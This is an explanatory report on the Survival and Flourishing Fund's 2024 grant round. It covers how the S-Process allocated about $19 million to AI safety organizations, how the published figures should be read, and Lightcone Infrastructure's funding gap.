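# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant round and what it meant for grantees

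## How the 2024 round turned judgments into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps donors decide which projects to support for the sake of humanity's long-term survival. It describes itself as a "virtual fund". It gathers applications, recruits evaluators and publishes recommendations, but donors provide the money and can depart from its advice. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set it up with support from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Its first money, about $2 million in 2019, came from a charity that Tallinn had funded.

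Most SFF grantees work on the risks of advanced AI, a field in which SFF is a mid-sized donor. Its second round of 2023 came to $21.29 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and its 2024 round came to about $19 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and gives far more. In 2024 Tallinn was the only Funder, SFF's term for a donor whose money a round distributes. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder of SFF's main round in 2026, when the total rose to $63.64 million.

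SFF calls its procedure the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation" because the evaluators and the Funder use software to simulate many ways of delegating the money before the Funder settles on one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

### Getting into the round

Charities could apply until July 1, 2024, as could for-profit companies in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) asked applicants to write a long-form application, link to it in a second form, and then use the ID number from that form to request a speculation grant. This request was newly compulsory, and SFF warned that it would discard any application without one.

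A speculation grant is a fast grant that one person, called a "speculator", can approve before the round. By February 2025, SFF had given budgets to about 40 speculators, typically $400,000 each, according to its *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. The grant counts as an advance on what the round recommends, so an applicant who has already received $50,000 and is then recommended for $120,000 gets another $70,000. If the round recommends less than the applicant has already received, the applicant keeps the money but gets nothing more.

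SFF ties each speculator's future budget to how the round's evaluators later judge that speculator's grants. In SFF's example, a speculator named Alice starts with $200,000 and sends $50,000 to an institute, which leaves $150,000. The evaluators in the next round judge that grant to be as valuable as 33,000 of the round's most valuable dollars. Tallinn then sets the total for refilling all the speculators' budgets, in this case at three times the combined value of their grants on that scale. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 back and ends with $249,000. Her budget is only a record of how much SFF plans to listen to her, and none of the money is her own.

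Speculation grants also determined which applicants reached the evaluators. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), any applicant with at least $10,000 in speculation grants went through. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and served as both speculator and evaluator, thought this filter greatly improved the quality of the field. Of the 80 grantees on SFF's list, 21 had received exactly $10,000 in speculation grants, which suggests that speculators often gave just enough to get an applicant evaluated.

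The rule guaranteed consideration for applications with a speculation grant, but evaluators could also look at those without one. Some evidently did, because nine of the 80 grantees are listed without one. Eight of those nine got money from the Fairness Track, a small panel.

### Twelve recommenders in three tracks

SFF calls its evaluators recommenders, and draws up the list of candidates for that role with the Funder. For 2024 it kept its usual panel, now named the Main Track, with six recommenders, and added two panels of three recommenders each, one for fairness and one for freedom. The planned budget was $3 million to $10 million for the Main Track and $1 million to $3 million for each of the others. Applicants could flag themselves for one of the new tracks, but every eligible application went to all three tracks.

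SFF defined fairness and freedom broadly. It considered a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances", and free when individuals and groups can follow their own aims without arbitrary interference from the powerful. The Fairness Track was for work that would give the global majority more say over AI, resist monopoly in AI development, prevent abuses that stem from discrimination, and widen representation in AI governance. The Freedom Track was for work that would protect privacy, property, free association and free speech, including speakers' ability to reach an audience, and let self-governing territories try different rules for technology.

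SFF argued that the left or the right tends to adopt a value as its own, and that a panel seeking bipartisan consensus will then underrate it, even if everyone would benefit. Separate panels that openly held the value were meant to correct for this. SFF also said that neither track existed to support left-leaning or right-leaning causes in general.

The Freedom Track's mandate was loose in practice. Mowshowitz, who was on the track, asked at the first session how much weight freedom should carry and was told to give it some weight but still consider other factors. Few applications made a strong case on freedom. He favored the ones that did and otherwise backed what seemed best to him.

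SFF keeps recommenders anonymous unless they choose otherwise, and six of the twelve agreed to be named. The blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting site Metaculus, sat on the Main Track. Mowshowitz and the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson sat on the Freedom Track, and Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face, sat on the Fairness Track.

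Each track held three or four three-hour meetings. Before and between meetings, the recommenders read applications, interviewed some applicants and entered valuations in SFF's software. They could revise these valuations until the end of the last meeting. SFF required them to skim every application that had a speculation grant, but they chose which ones to study.

### Taking turns, $1,000 at a time

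For each applicant, a recommender enters a marginal value function, which states how much each further dollar is worth given what the applicant already has. This value can fall as the sum grows but cannot rise. Let v<sub>i</sub>(j, x) be the value that recommender i places on the next dollar to applicant j once j has x dollars. The allocation then works as follows.

1. Every recommender enters these functions and adjusts them after discussion.
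2. Tallinn enters a similar function for each recommender, stating how much it is worth to let that person direct a further dollar. This settles how much of the money each one steers.
3. The software cycles through the recommenders. On i's turn, $1,000 of i's budget goes to the applicant with the highest v<sub>i</sub>(j, x), where x includes what every other recommender has given so far.
4. The applicant's total rises by $1,000 and the turn passes on, until all the budgets are empty.

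In a hypothetical example of what this rule favors, recommenders A and B have $3,000 each. A values the first $1,000 to applicant P at 10, the second at 9 and the third at 8, and values each $1,000 to applicant Q at 6. B values each $1,000 at 0 if it goes to P and 6 if it goes to Q.

| Turn | Recommender | Value of next $1,000 to P | Value of next $1,000 to Q | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
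| 1 | A | 10 | 6 | P |
| 2 | B | 0 | 6 | Q |
| 3 | A | 9 | 6 | P |
| 4 | B | 0 | 6 | Q |
| 5 | A | 8 | 6 | P |
| 6 | B | 0 | 6 | Q |

P and Q end with $3,000 each. If the two recommenders had instead pooled their money and followed the average of their valuations, P's first three $1,000s would have scored 5, 4.5 and 4, every $1,000 to Q would have scored 6, and Q would have received all $6,000. Under turn-taking, one strong supporter outweighs mild general approval. SFF intends this, and said in its announcement that the system favors things that at least one recommender is excited to fund and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. No one holds a veto either. A grant to the Charter Cities Institute stayed on the list even though two recommenders publicly disowned it.

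Taking turns also means the recommenders don't have to agree on a unit. If A multiplied every number by ten, the table would stay the same, because A's valuations are compared only with each other. The average would change a lot, with P's first $1,000 now scoring 50 and Q's 33.

Recusal can shrink an applicant's grant for the same reason. A recommender who is recused over a conflict of interest cannot fund the applicant concerned. In earlier rounds, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the others voted on them; a recused member could still answer questions about the applicant. In the example, if A is recused from P, all of A's money goes to Q and P gets nothing. An applicant can lose most of its grant this way if its strongest supporters are all recused for being too close to it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, raised this problem about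 its own result.

SFF also gave the average a limited role by creating a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated participant that directs its own budget using the equally weighted average of all the recommenders' valuations. About $1.7 million of the round's $19 million went through it, including the entire recommendations for three grantees that received nothing from the three tracks. It also gave recommenders a reason to carefully assess applicants they didn't plan to fund. Mowshowitz entered estimates for all of them because every estimate affected the average.

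One weakness of turn-taking is that it rewards recommenders for giving low values to projects that others will fund. Suppose A and B have $3,000 each, and both value the first three $1,000s to P at 10, 9 and 8 and a fourth at nothing. A's second choice is R and B's is Q, each valued at 6, and neither cares about the other's. If both are honest, A pays $2,000 of P's cost and B pays $1,000, which leaves $2,000 for Q and $1,000 for R. If B pretends not to care about P, A pays for all of it and Q gets $3,000. Something similar happened openly in 2024, when Mowshowitz marked down talent programs and other "meta" projects, partly because he expected other recommenders to rank them highly.

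Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process and heads Lightcone, explained the intended safeguard to Austin Chen in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*. The Funder decides last, after seeing the recommenders' reasoning and the simulated grants, and can shift money away from anyone who seems to be gaming the system. The Funder can also see what an extra million dollars would buy before committing it, and can withdraw if they dislike the result. This protects the donor well, but it protects applicants only to the extent that the Funder notices the gaming, and a low number entered for tactical reasons looks much like an honest one.

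In 2024 Tallinn could also adjust the grant amounts at the end, so the published figures are the software's output with any changes he made. He could still make grants that the process had not endorsed. SFF planned to announce the results in September or October and to pay within three weeks to three months of the announcement, after subtracting speculation grants. It cautioned that a few grants might fall through if they were too difficult to finalize. The round did not include matching pledges, which SFF first used in 2025.

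### What Mowshowitz found wrong

Mowshowitz had also been a recommender in 2021, and his account of 2024 is largely a comparison of the two rounds. Applications had more than doubled, to well over 100 after the entry filter, while the time available had stayed the same. He compared the work to "blitz chess", with about $1 million depending on each recommender's choices. Most applications got one reading and a quick estimate, while a few got a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes.

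SFF handled the volume of applications mainly by using the speculation grant filter and letting recommenders skim proposals, but neither measure kept up. A recommender in the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the required tasks alone took far more than the promised 30 hours. SFF's team replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. Habryka, talking to Chen, objected to the principle of skimming and wanted recommenders to specialize in fields they know. His objection seems right for this algorithm in particular, because an applicant needs one recommender who understands the project and is enthusiastic about it, and hurried readings by eleven others do little to produce one.

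With so little time, Mowshowitz felt most confident when he had a signal that was hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or an achievement he could check himself. He admitted that this favored insiders and doubted that he had corrected for it enough. Turn-taking helps outsiders somewhat, since they have to win over only one recommender. But the entry rule makes it harder for them, because they must usually first persuade one of a few dozen speculators, who increase their own budgets by backing what recommenders will like. Four of the six named recommenders also appear on SFF's public list of speculators from February 2025. The Fairness Track's eight grantees without speculation grants are the best evidence that money could reach people outside that circle, although some of them may have had a contact on the panel, since recommenders can also invite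 applications.

The new tracks made it hard to divide up so many applications, because Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two other recommenders. Some separation was intentional, since SFF wanted the values judged by people who held them. The software linked the panels through the running totals and the synthetic mean recommender, but these gave only numbers, not reasons, so a Freedom Track member could not learn from them that someone on the Main Track had already interviewed an applicant and been unimpressed. SFF kept the structure anyway. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) again lists twelve recommenders in three tracks, with Mowshowitz, Watson and Solaiman returning.

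The design changed more in how it handled inflated requests. In 2021 recommenders described each applicant with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and the bend of the curve between them. With no bend, the value of the next dollar after a grant of x dollars is v(x) = v<sub>0</sub>(1 − x/L), where v<sub>0</sub> is the value of the first dollar and L is the amount at which further money becomes useless. For an applicant that could use only $100,000, the value fell by half at $50,000. For one that persuaded the recommender it could use $500,000, the value at that point was still 90 percent of v<sub>0</sub>. Asking for more therefore made even the first $100,000 easier to get, ahead of rivals that needed the money just as much.

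Mowshowitz had pointed this out after the 2021 round, and in 2024 he met many applicants who asked for far more than they had ever spent. By then recommenders could build each curve from several straight segments, so they could value an applicant's first $100,000 very highly and anything beyond it almost not at all. He also went through the list once just to adjust for the size of requests, rewarding modest ones. He guessed that asking for more still helps on average, though less than before, and that it backfired with at least one recommender.

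Some organizations had good reason to ask for more than a recommender's entire budget. Mowshowitz's examples were METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thought well of both but judged that groups with such a clear public case could raise money elsewhere. He therefore put a low value on large grants to them, though he saw some value in small ones as endorsements, and saved most of his budget for applicants who would struggle to find another donor.

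## Where the $19 million went and how to read the figures

SFF expected to distribute between $5 million and $15 million in the 2024 round but recommended $19.01 million. Of this, $11.78 million came from the Main Track, $3.29 million from the Freedom Track, $2.26 million from the Fairness Track and $1.69 million from the synthetic mean recommender. The Main and Freedom Tracks exceeded their planned budgets, while the Fairness Track stayed within its budget. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (2024), Benjamin Todd, who sat on the Main Track but was writing in a personal capacity, attributed the overrun to the number of attractive projects.

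SFF also gives a larger total of $19.86 million, the amount it expected grantees to receive. The extra $0.85 million comes from speculation grants that exceeded the round's recommendations. Neither total covers the separate round on verification mechanisms for AI hardware, which Tallinn funded with the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, 2024). For scale, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that his donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024.

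### The largest grants

The 80 grants ranged from $5,000 to $1.621 million, and half were below about $144,000. The twelve largest totaled $8.8 million, or 46 percent of the money recommended. In the table, "new money" is what remained to be paid after SFF subtracted the speculation grant.

| Field | Grantee | Recommended | Largest source | Speculation grant | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
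| Research | Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | Main, 92% | $50,000 | $1,096,000 |
| Research | Palisade Research | $586,000 | Main, 100% | $230,000 | $356,000 |
| Research | AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | Fairness, 78% | None | $538,000 |
| Governance | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | Main, 93% | $1,120,000 | $501,000 |
| Governance | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | Main, 96% | $110,000 | $973,000 |
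| Governance | Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | Main, 94% | $40,000 | $540,000 |
| Governance | Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | Main, 75% | $25,000 | $493,000 |
| Field-building | MATS Research | $639,000 | Main, 100% | $55,000 | $584,000 |
| Field-building | AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $530,000 | Main, 100% | $20,000 | $510,000 |
| Field-building | Longview Philanthropy | $522,000 | Main, 100% | $10,000 | $512,000 |
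| Field-building | Tarbell Fellowship | $520,000 | Main, 98% | $10,000 | $510,000 |
| Field-building | Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | Main, 85% | $420,000 | $93,500 |

The Center for AI Safety and its political arm, the Action Fund, together received about one dollar in seven. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation is a Republican-leaning one in the United States. Palisade builds demonstrations to show policymakers what AI systems can do. MATS runs fellowships for AI safety researchers, and Tarbell runs them for journalists. Longview advises large donors, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund passes money on in small grants, often to individuals.

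On this grouping, governance received the most, $3.8 million, followed by field-building with $2.7 million and research with $2.3 million. But the Center for AI Safety does research, field-building and advocacy, and counting it under field-building would put that category narrowly ahead of governance.

### The sums in brackets

SFF prints a second figure in brackets, marked †, next to 71 of the 80 recommendations. This is the speculation grant, which SFF deducts from what it pays after the round. In most rows the recommendation already includes this grant, so adding the two figures would count most of the bracketed money twice.

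The Action Fund has the largest grant in the round, but speculators had already given it $1.12 million, so the round brought it $501,000 in new money. The Center for AI Safety had a smaller recommendation but received more than twice as much new money. Across the whole round, speculators had already paid out $3.99 million of the $19.01 million, which left $15.02 million to distribute.

In seven rows the bracketed sum is larger than the recommendation. These grantees kept their speculation grants and got nothing more.

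| Grantee | Speculation grant | Recommended | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, Australian National University | $480,000 | $32,000 | $448,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $260,000 | $53,000 | $207,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $210,000 | $145,000 | $65,000 |
| Palladium Magazine | $100,000 | $42,000 | $58,000 |
| Technology Strategy Roleplay | $49,256 | $9,000 | $40,256 |
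| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $170,000 | $154,000 | $16,000 |
| AI Safety Info | $60,000 | $47,000 | $13,000 |

The excesses add up to $847,256, which matches the $0.85 million that SFF reports separately. More than half of that total comes from the Australian lab, where speculators had paid fifteen times what the recommenders later endorsed.

The deduction rule may have lowered the recommendations in these seven rows, so they don't necessarily show that the speculators overrated the projects. Up to the size of the speculation grant, a recommender's money only covers a payment that SFF has already made, and the applicant gains nothing from it. A recommender who didn't expect the total to exceed the speculation grant had a good reason to spend elsewhere.

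Mowshowitz, one of the recommenders, gave three of the seven groups his highest confidence rating in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), which recommended charities to outside donors after the round. The three were the Effective Institutions Project, AI Safety Info, and Intelligence Rising, the AI scenario game that Technology Strategy Roleplay runs.

### Most grants came from one track

Under the turn-taking rule, an applicant needs a strong supporter more than wide approval, and the results fit this. Of the 80 grants, 36 came entirely from one track: 15 from Freedom, 14 from Main and 7 from Fairness. Another 11 got at least 90 percent of their money from one track. Only FAR AI, Tarbell and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received money from all three tracks, and the Centre got all but $46,000 of its $1.083 million from Main.

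A zero in a track's column doesn't necessarily mean its recommenders disliked the applicant. The software accounts for what an applicant has already received, so the Freedom Track's recommenders could have liked MATS and still given it nothing because the Main Track had funded it first. Other zeros were probably deliberate. Mowshowitz considered organizations that pass money on to others "clearly wrong choices from within SFF", though reasonable ones for small donors with little time. His track gave nothing to two such organizations, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Manifund. SFF doesn't publish individual recommenders' allocations, so a large Main Track grant could reflect enthusiasm from one recommender or from six.

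Three grants came only from the synthetic mean recommender: $97,000 for The Future Society, $70,000 for Pour Demain and $27,000 for History Lab at Columbia University. Their average valuations were high enough to get money, but no individual recommender ranked them high enough to fund them. The synthetic mean recommender also supplied more than half the money for six other grants. All nine grants were below $100,000, so broad approval without a strong supporter brought in fairly little money in this round.

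### Why a small grant need not be a low verdict

Some grants were small because recommenders expected others to pay. Mowshowitz rated METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) highly but thought they could raise money elsewhere, which fits what they received. He also noted that METR's budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's. METR was recommended for $204,000, with only $2,000 of it from his track. MIRI was recommended for $54,000, all from his track, and had already received $40,000 of that as a speculation grant.

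Other grants were small because the recommenders ran out of money. Mowshowitz knew he couldn't fund even all the applicants he most wanted to support. Todd called SecureBio, which works on biological risks, one of the best organizations in its field and would have been happy to see it get $1 million, but it got $254,000. He also pointed out that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, had a budget in the millions but received about $250,000.

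According to Mowshowitz, other recommenders paid a lot of attention to whether salaries were too high and what share of a project's costs SFF could fairly be expected to cover. He worried more that nonprofit salaries were too low. An applicant could therefore receive less money because of its pay scale or its other donors, even if everyone agreed that its work was good.

### The gap that Good Ventures left

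The assumption that someone else will pay depends on who else is giving. Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, which Open Philanthropy advises on grants.

By Todd's account, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding four kinds of work:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
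- "post-alignment" questions, such as whether digital minds can be sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning, including LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI
- outreach to high school students

He added several kinds of recipients that Open Philanthropy didn't fund or funded only in part. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence, and foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had also judged some groups to be below its standard.

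Todd guessed that many of these organizations could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that in the SFF round, a dollar given to them had to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good to win support. He showed no calculation for either figure, but SFF's largest grants are broadly consistent with his account. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund received nothing from Open Philanthropy, according to Todd, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Foundation for American Innovation and Lightcone all belong to categories on his lists. SFF recommended $4.9 million for these five, about a quarter of the round. MIRI is on his list too, which gives some reason to doubt Mowshowitz's confidence that it could raise money elsewhere.

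Good Ventures (2024) described a much smaller change, putting the areas it was leaving at less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and explained that its leaders had spread their attention too thin. Both accounts can be right, because a small share of a very large donor's budget can be most of a small field's income, and Todd's lists include work that Good Ventures had never fully funded.

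Good Ventures did not name the areas it was leaving. Alexander Berger, who heads Open Philanthropy, named only one possible new area it did not plan to fund, research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) also called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said that grants used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, and that he wanted other donors to share the responsibility. Some commenters asked for a full list so that other donors could see which areas lacked funding. Todd's categories, which he stressed were his own, partly answered that request.

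In the replies to Todd's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that it had convinced him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, so he could donate quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested the Long-Term Future Fund, especially for donors less optimistic about policy work. Austin Chen recommended the grant program of Manifund, his own organization.

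In October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures had become open to work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, more right-of-center AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future. He did not mention the rationality community. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November.

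### What another $5 million or $10 million would have funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulates the round with an extra $5 million and an extra $10 million to show other donors where the gaps were. SFF divided the extra money among the recommenders according to Tallinn's valuations of them, then allocated it using their existing marginal value functions. It published only additions of at least $100,000 or at least 10 percent of what the organization had asked for.

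These seven grantees would have gained the most from the extra $10 million:

| Grantee | Recommended in the round | Added with $5 million more | Added with $10 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $530,000 | $280,000 | $550,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $364,000 | $190,000 | $450,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $220,000 | $440,000 |
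| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $180,000 | $370,000 |
| Basis Research Institute | $296,000 | $170,000 | $350,000 |

The published additions total $2.9 million in the first simulation and $8.14 million in the second. The reporting threshold probably explains most of the shortfall. Of the 54 listed recipients, 29 have a zero in the $5 million column and a positive sum in the $10 million column, and many of them may have gained amounts too small to publish in the first simulation.

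Nearly all of the extra $10 million in the simulation would have gone to organizations that the round had already funded. Niagara University, the Sentience Institute and the University of Louisville Foundation appear only in the simulation and would have received $70,000 in total. The unmet demand that SFF measured therefore came mostly from existing grantees that could use more money. METR would have gained $120,000, while MIRI has no entry of its own.

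The simulation shows where recommenders would have sent more money, but does not measure how much good that money would do. Each recommender rated the extra dollars to a grantee no higher than the earlier ones, because marginal values can only stay level or fall. Todd considered the list a source of ideas but not "super reliable", because recommenders had put less thought into grants at that level.

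## Lightcone's grant, its funding gap and other grantees' accounts

Lightcone Infrastructure received the round's twelfth-largest recommendation, $513,500, while it was running out of money. On November 30, Oliver Habryka asked readers of *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months, when Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank.

Lightcone runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the public discussion of AI safety research takes place. It also owns Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that is now a conference campus. Lightcone and SFF built the S-Process software together, so SFF was funding a developer of its own grantmaking software. Habryka estimated that the software had helped distribute over $100 million in five years. Lightcone never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on existential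 risk, because Habryka was one of its fund managers and was wary of such conflicts of interest.

Lightcone expected to need about $2 million in a normal year. The extra million was a deferred interest payment. Lighthaven has a mortgage of about $20 million, with interest of $1 million a year. Lightcone had negotiated to move the payment due in November 2024 to March 2025, so two payments would fall within twelve months. Tallinn, the round's only Funder, provided the mortgage.

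### Why Habryka expected little from SFF

The FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF had provided most of Lightcone's money. The Future Fund closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. SFF was still willing to fund it, but Habryka gave two reasons why SFF could not fill the gap.

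One was recusal, which has typically barred about half of SFF's recommenders from funding Lightcone because its staff are friends with many of the people SFF recruits. This may not reduce the grant, because the remaining recommenders can give more. Suppose six recommenders would all stop funding Lightcone once its total reached $600,000. If all six take part, each gives $100,000. If three are recused, the other three can give $200,000 each, and Lightcone gets the same amount. Lightcone loses out only if the recused recommenders are its keenest supporters, as friends may well be, or if the others have better uses for their budgets.

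SFF doesn't publish recusals, but one may explain why the Freedom Track gave Lightcone only $28,000. Mowshowitz, one of the track's three members, has publicly named Lightcone his top pick among charities, but he also sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to house Lightcone.

The other reason was a debt to Tallinn. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sued Lightcone to recover the Future Fund's grants. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received, and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. Tallinn and SFF's parent organization paid for the settlement as an advance on future donations. In return, Tallinn planned to pay only half of any future recommendation until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million. Habryka said this was less than the settlement because of the settlement negotiations and because Tallinn thought the lower sum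 was fairer.

From this Habryka estimated, "extremely roughly", that one sixth of Lightcone's 2022 funding remained. The estimate treats the three institutions as equal. Two thirds of the funding was gone, and half of the remaining third would go toward the advance, which leaves 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The estimate does not account for recusals, presumably because they had already limited SFF's grants in 2022.

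SFF decides its grants afresh each round, so the remaining sixth was not guaranteed. Lightcone had been spending $8 million a year before it cut back in 2023. One sixth of that is about $1.3 million, well over twice what the 2024 round recommended.

### Two ways to read $513,500

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list includes recommendations for Lightcone of $439,000 from the Main Track, $28,000 from the Freedom Track and $47,000 from the synthetic mean recommender. Speculators had already awarded $420,000 of this total, so at most $93,500 was new money. That would have covered about eleven days of Lightcone's spending at $3 million a year.

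SFF does not say whether the published figure is from before or after Tallinn's halving. This affects how long the withholding lasts, because collecting $1.29 million this way takes $2.58 million in recommendations.

| | If $513,500 is before halving | If $513,500 is after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Full recommendation | $513,500 | $1,027,000 |
| Paid to Lightcone | $256,750 | $513,500 |
| Withheld | $256,750 | $513,500 |
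| Rounds of this size needed to withhold $1.29 million | 5.0 | 2.5 |

If the halving also covers speculation grants, as in the first reading, speculators had already paid Lightcone more than it was due from the round, so it received no new money.

Two clues favor the second reading. Lightcone's 2024 total is the only one on the list that isn't in whole thousands, and halving $1,027,000 would produce that figure, $513,500. Also, in December 2025 Habryka expected the withholding to be nearly finished if that winter's fundraiser met its target. Half of the $1,311,000 that SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2025 is $655,500. Adding $513,500 from 2024 brings the withheld sum to 91 percent of $1.29 million, while adding $256,750 brings it to only 71 percent.

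But this calculation assumes that the 2025 figure is from before the halving. That would mean SFF published the two years' figures on different bases, so the question remains open.

It is also unclear whether Habryka knew the result when he wrote his appeal, because he never mentioned it. The evaluation was over by then, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had aimed to distribute the money by the end of October and he linked to Mowshowitz's account of the round. Knowing the result would have changed little, since the new money covered at most 3 percent of what he was asking for.

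### Did funders leave for reasons other than cost-effectiveness?

Habryka told donors that none of Lightcone's past funders had lowered their opinion of its cost-effectiveness and they had left for other reasons. If that was true, Lightcone was an unusually good opportunity, because the people who normally pick the best projects were unable to fund it.

This is plainly true of the Future Fund, which no longer existed, and mostly true of Open Philanthropy. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in the discussion of the fundraiser that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But Good Ventures had exited before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue its funding, he wrote, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He also guessed that extra money loses value faster for Lightcone than for many other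 grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, though he called those numbers very made-up.

Habryka's main quantitative evidence was two surveys in which Open Philanthropy asked people in the field what had helped them get involved or become more effective. In 2020, it estimated that LessWrong had cost $46 per point of impact, against $88 for 80,000 Hours and $9 for SPARC, a program run mostly by volunteers. For the 2023 survey, Habryka divided each organization's mentions by its budget and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this "an abuse of numbers". The figures are also past averages, so they don't measure what an additional donation would achieve.

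The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of a larger round is less favorable to Lightcone. Lightcone is not among the organizations listed as gaining from an extra $10 million, which means it would have received less than $100,000 of it. Recusals may partly explain this, since recommenders barred from funding Lightcone would have controlled some of the extra money. Still, the recommenders who were free to fund Lightcone evidently preferred to send most of the extra money elsewhere.

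A donor who gave $3,000 took a similar view in the comments. He thought Lightcone was a good place to donate until it had raised the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid major cuts, but that further money would probably do more good elsewhere. Habryka's claim about why funders left therefore holds up fairly well, but it does not establish that Lightcone was the best use of additional donations.

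### Doubts about Lighthaven

Many of the commenters' questions were about the campus, Lighthaven. Lightcone bought the property for $16.5 million when FTX was encouraging it to expand. Lighthaven lost $800,000 after interest in 2024, and Habryka forecast that it would break even in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 forecast | 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
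| Upkeep, staff and taxes | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | None | $0.4 million |

One donor gave $500 but did not give more for fear that the cost of Lighthaven would sink LessWrong. Habryka replied that LessWrong was the greater burden because it had almost no income, while Lighthaven nearly paid for itself, apart from the late interest payment.

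A colleague of his then worked out the split for the coming year. Lighthaven's share would be the $1 million late payment plus about 35 percent of the $1.4 million cost of core staff ($490,000), which comes to just under half of the $3 million. The donor's worry was therefore reasonable for that year, though less so for later ones.

Revenue in 2025 was well above the forecast, but costs rose even more, partly because of some $300,000 in property tax that Lightcone hopes to recover through an exemption. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), around $500,000 of donated money went into Lighthaven, slightly more than the shortfall in the table.

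Several commenters wanted to fund only one of the two projects, but they disagreed about which. One saw far more value in Lighthaven and doubted that LessWrong was better than scattered independent blogs. Austin Chen gave $5,000 to Lightcone's earlier appeal on Manifund but suggested making Lighthaven a separate organization, since running a website and a venue take different skills. He was also uneasy about how luxurious the campus was.

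Habryka answered that separate donations would make no practical difference. Two thirds of the year's $3 million was mortgage interest, and missing a payment would bring Lightcone close to bankruptcy. Dismissing its specialized software engineers and a third of its core staff would cut spending by only about 20 percent.

Selling the campus might not have solved the problem either. Habryka thought most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and pay around $15 million, $5 million less than the mortgage. He considered $20 million a fairer estimate because Lightcone had shown the place could succeed as a conference venue, but he accepted that others might disagree.

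Another commenter asked whether the staff had considered halving their salaries, which appeared to average $230,000. Habryka said they had already done so, on average, for the past six to eight months, and that he had given up his own pay entirely and donated about $300,000. He said the $230,000 also included taxes, insurance, food and office costs, and estimated that actual salaries were about 20 percent lower.

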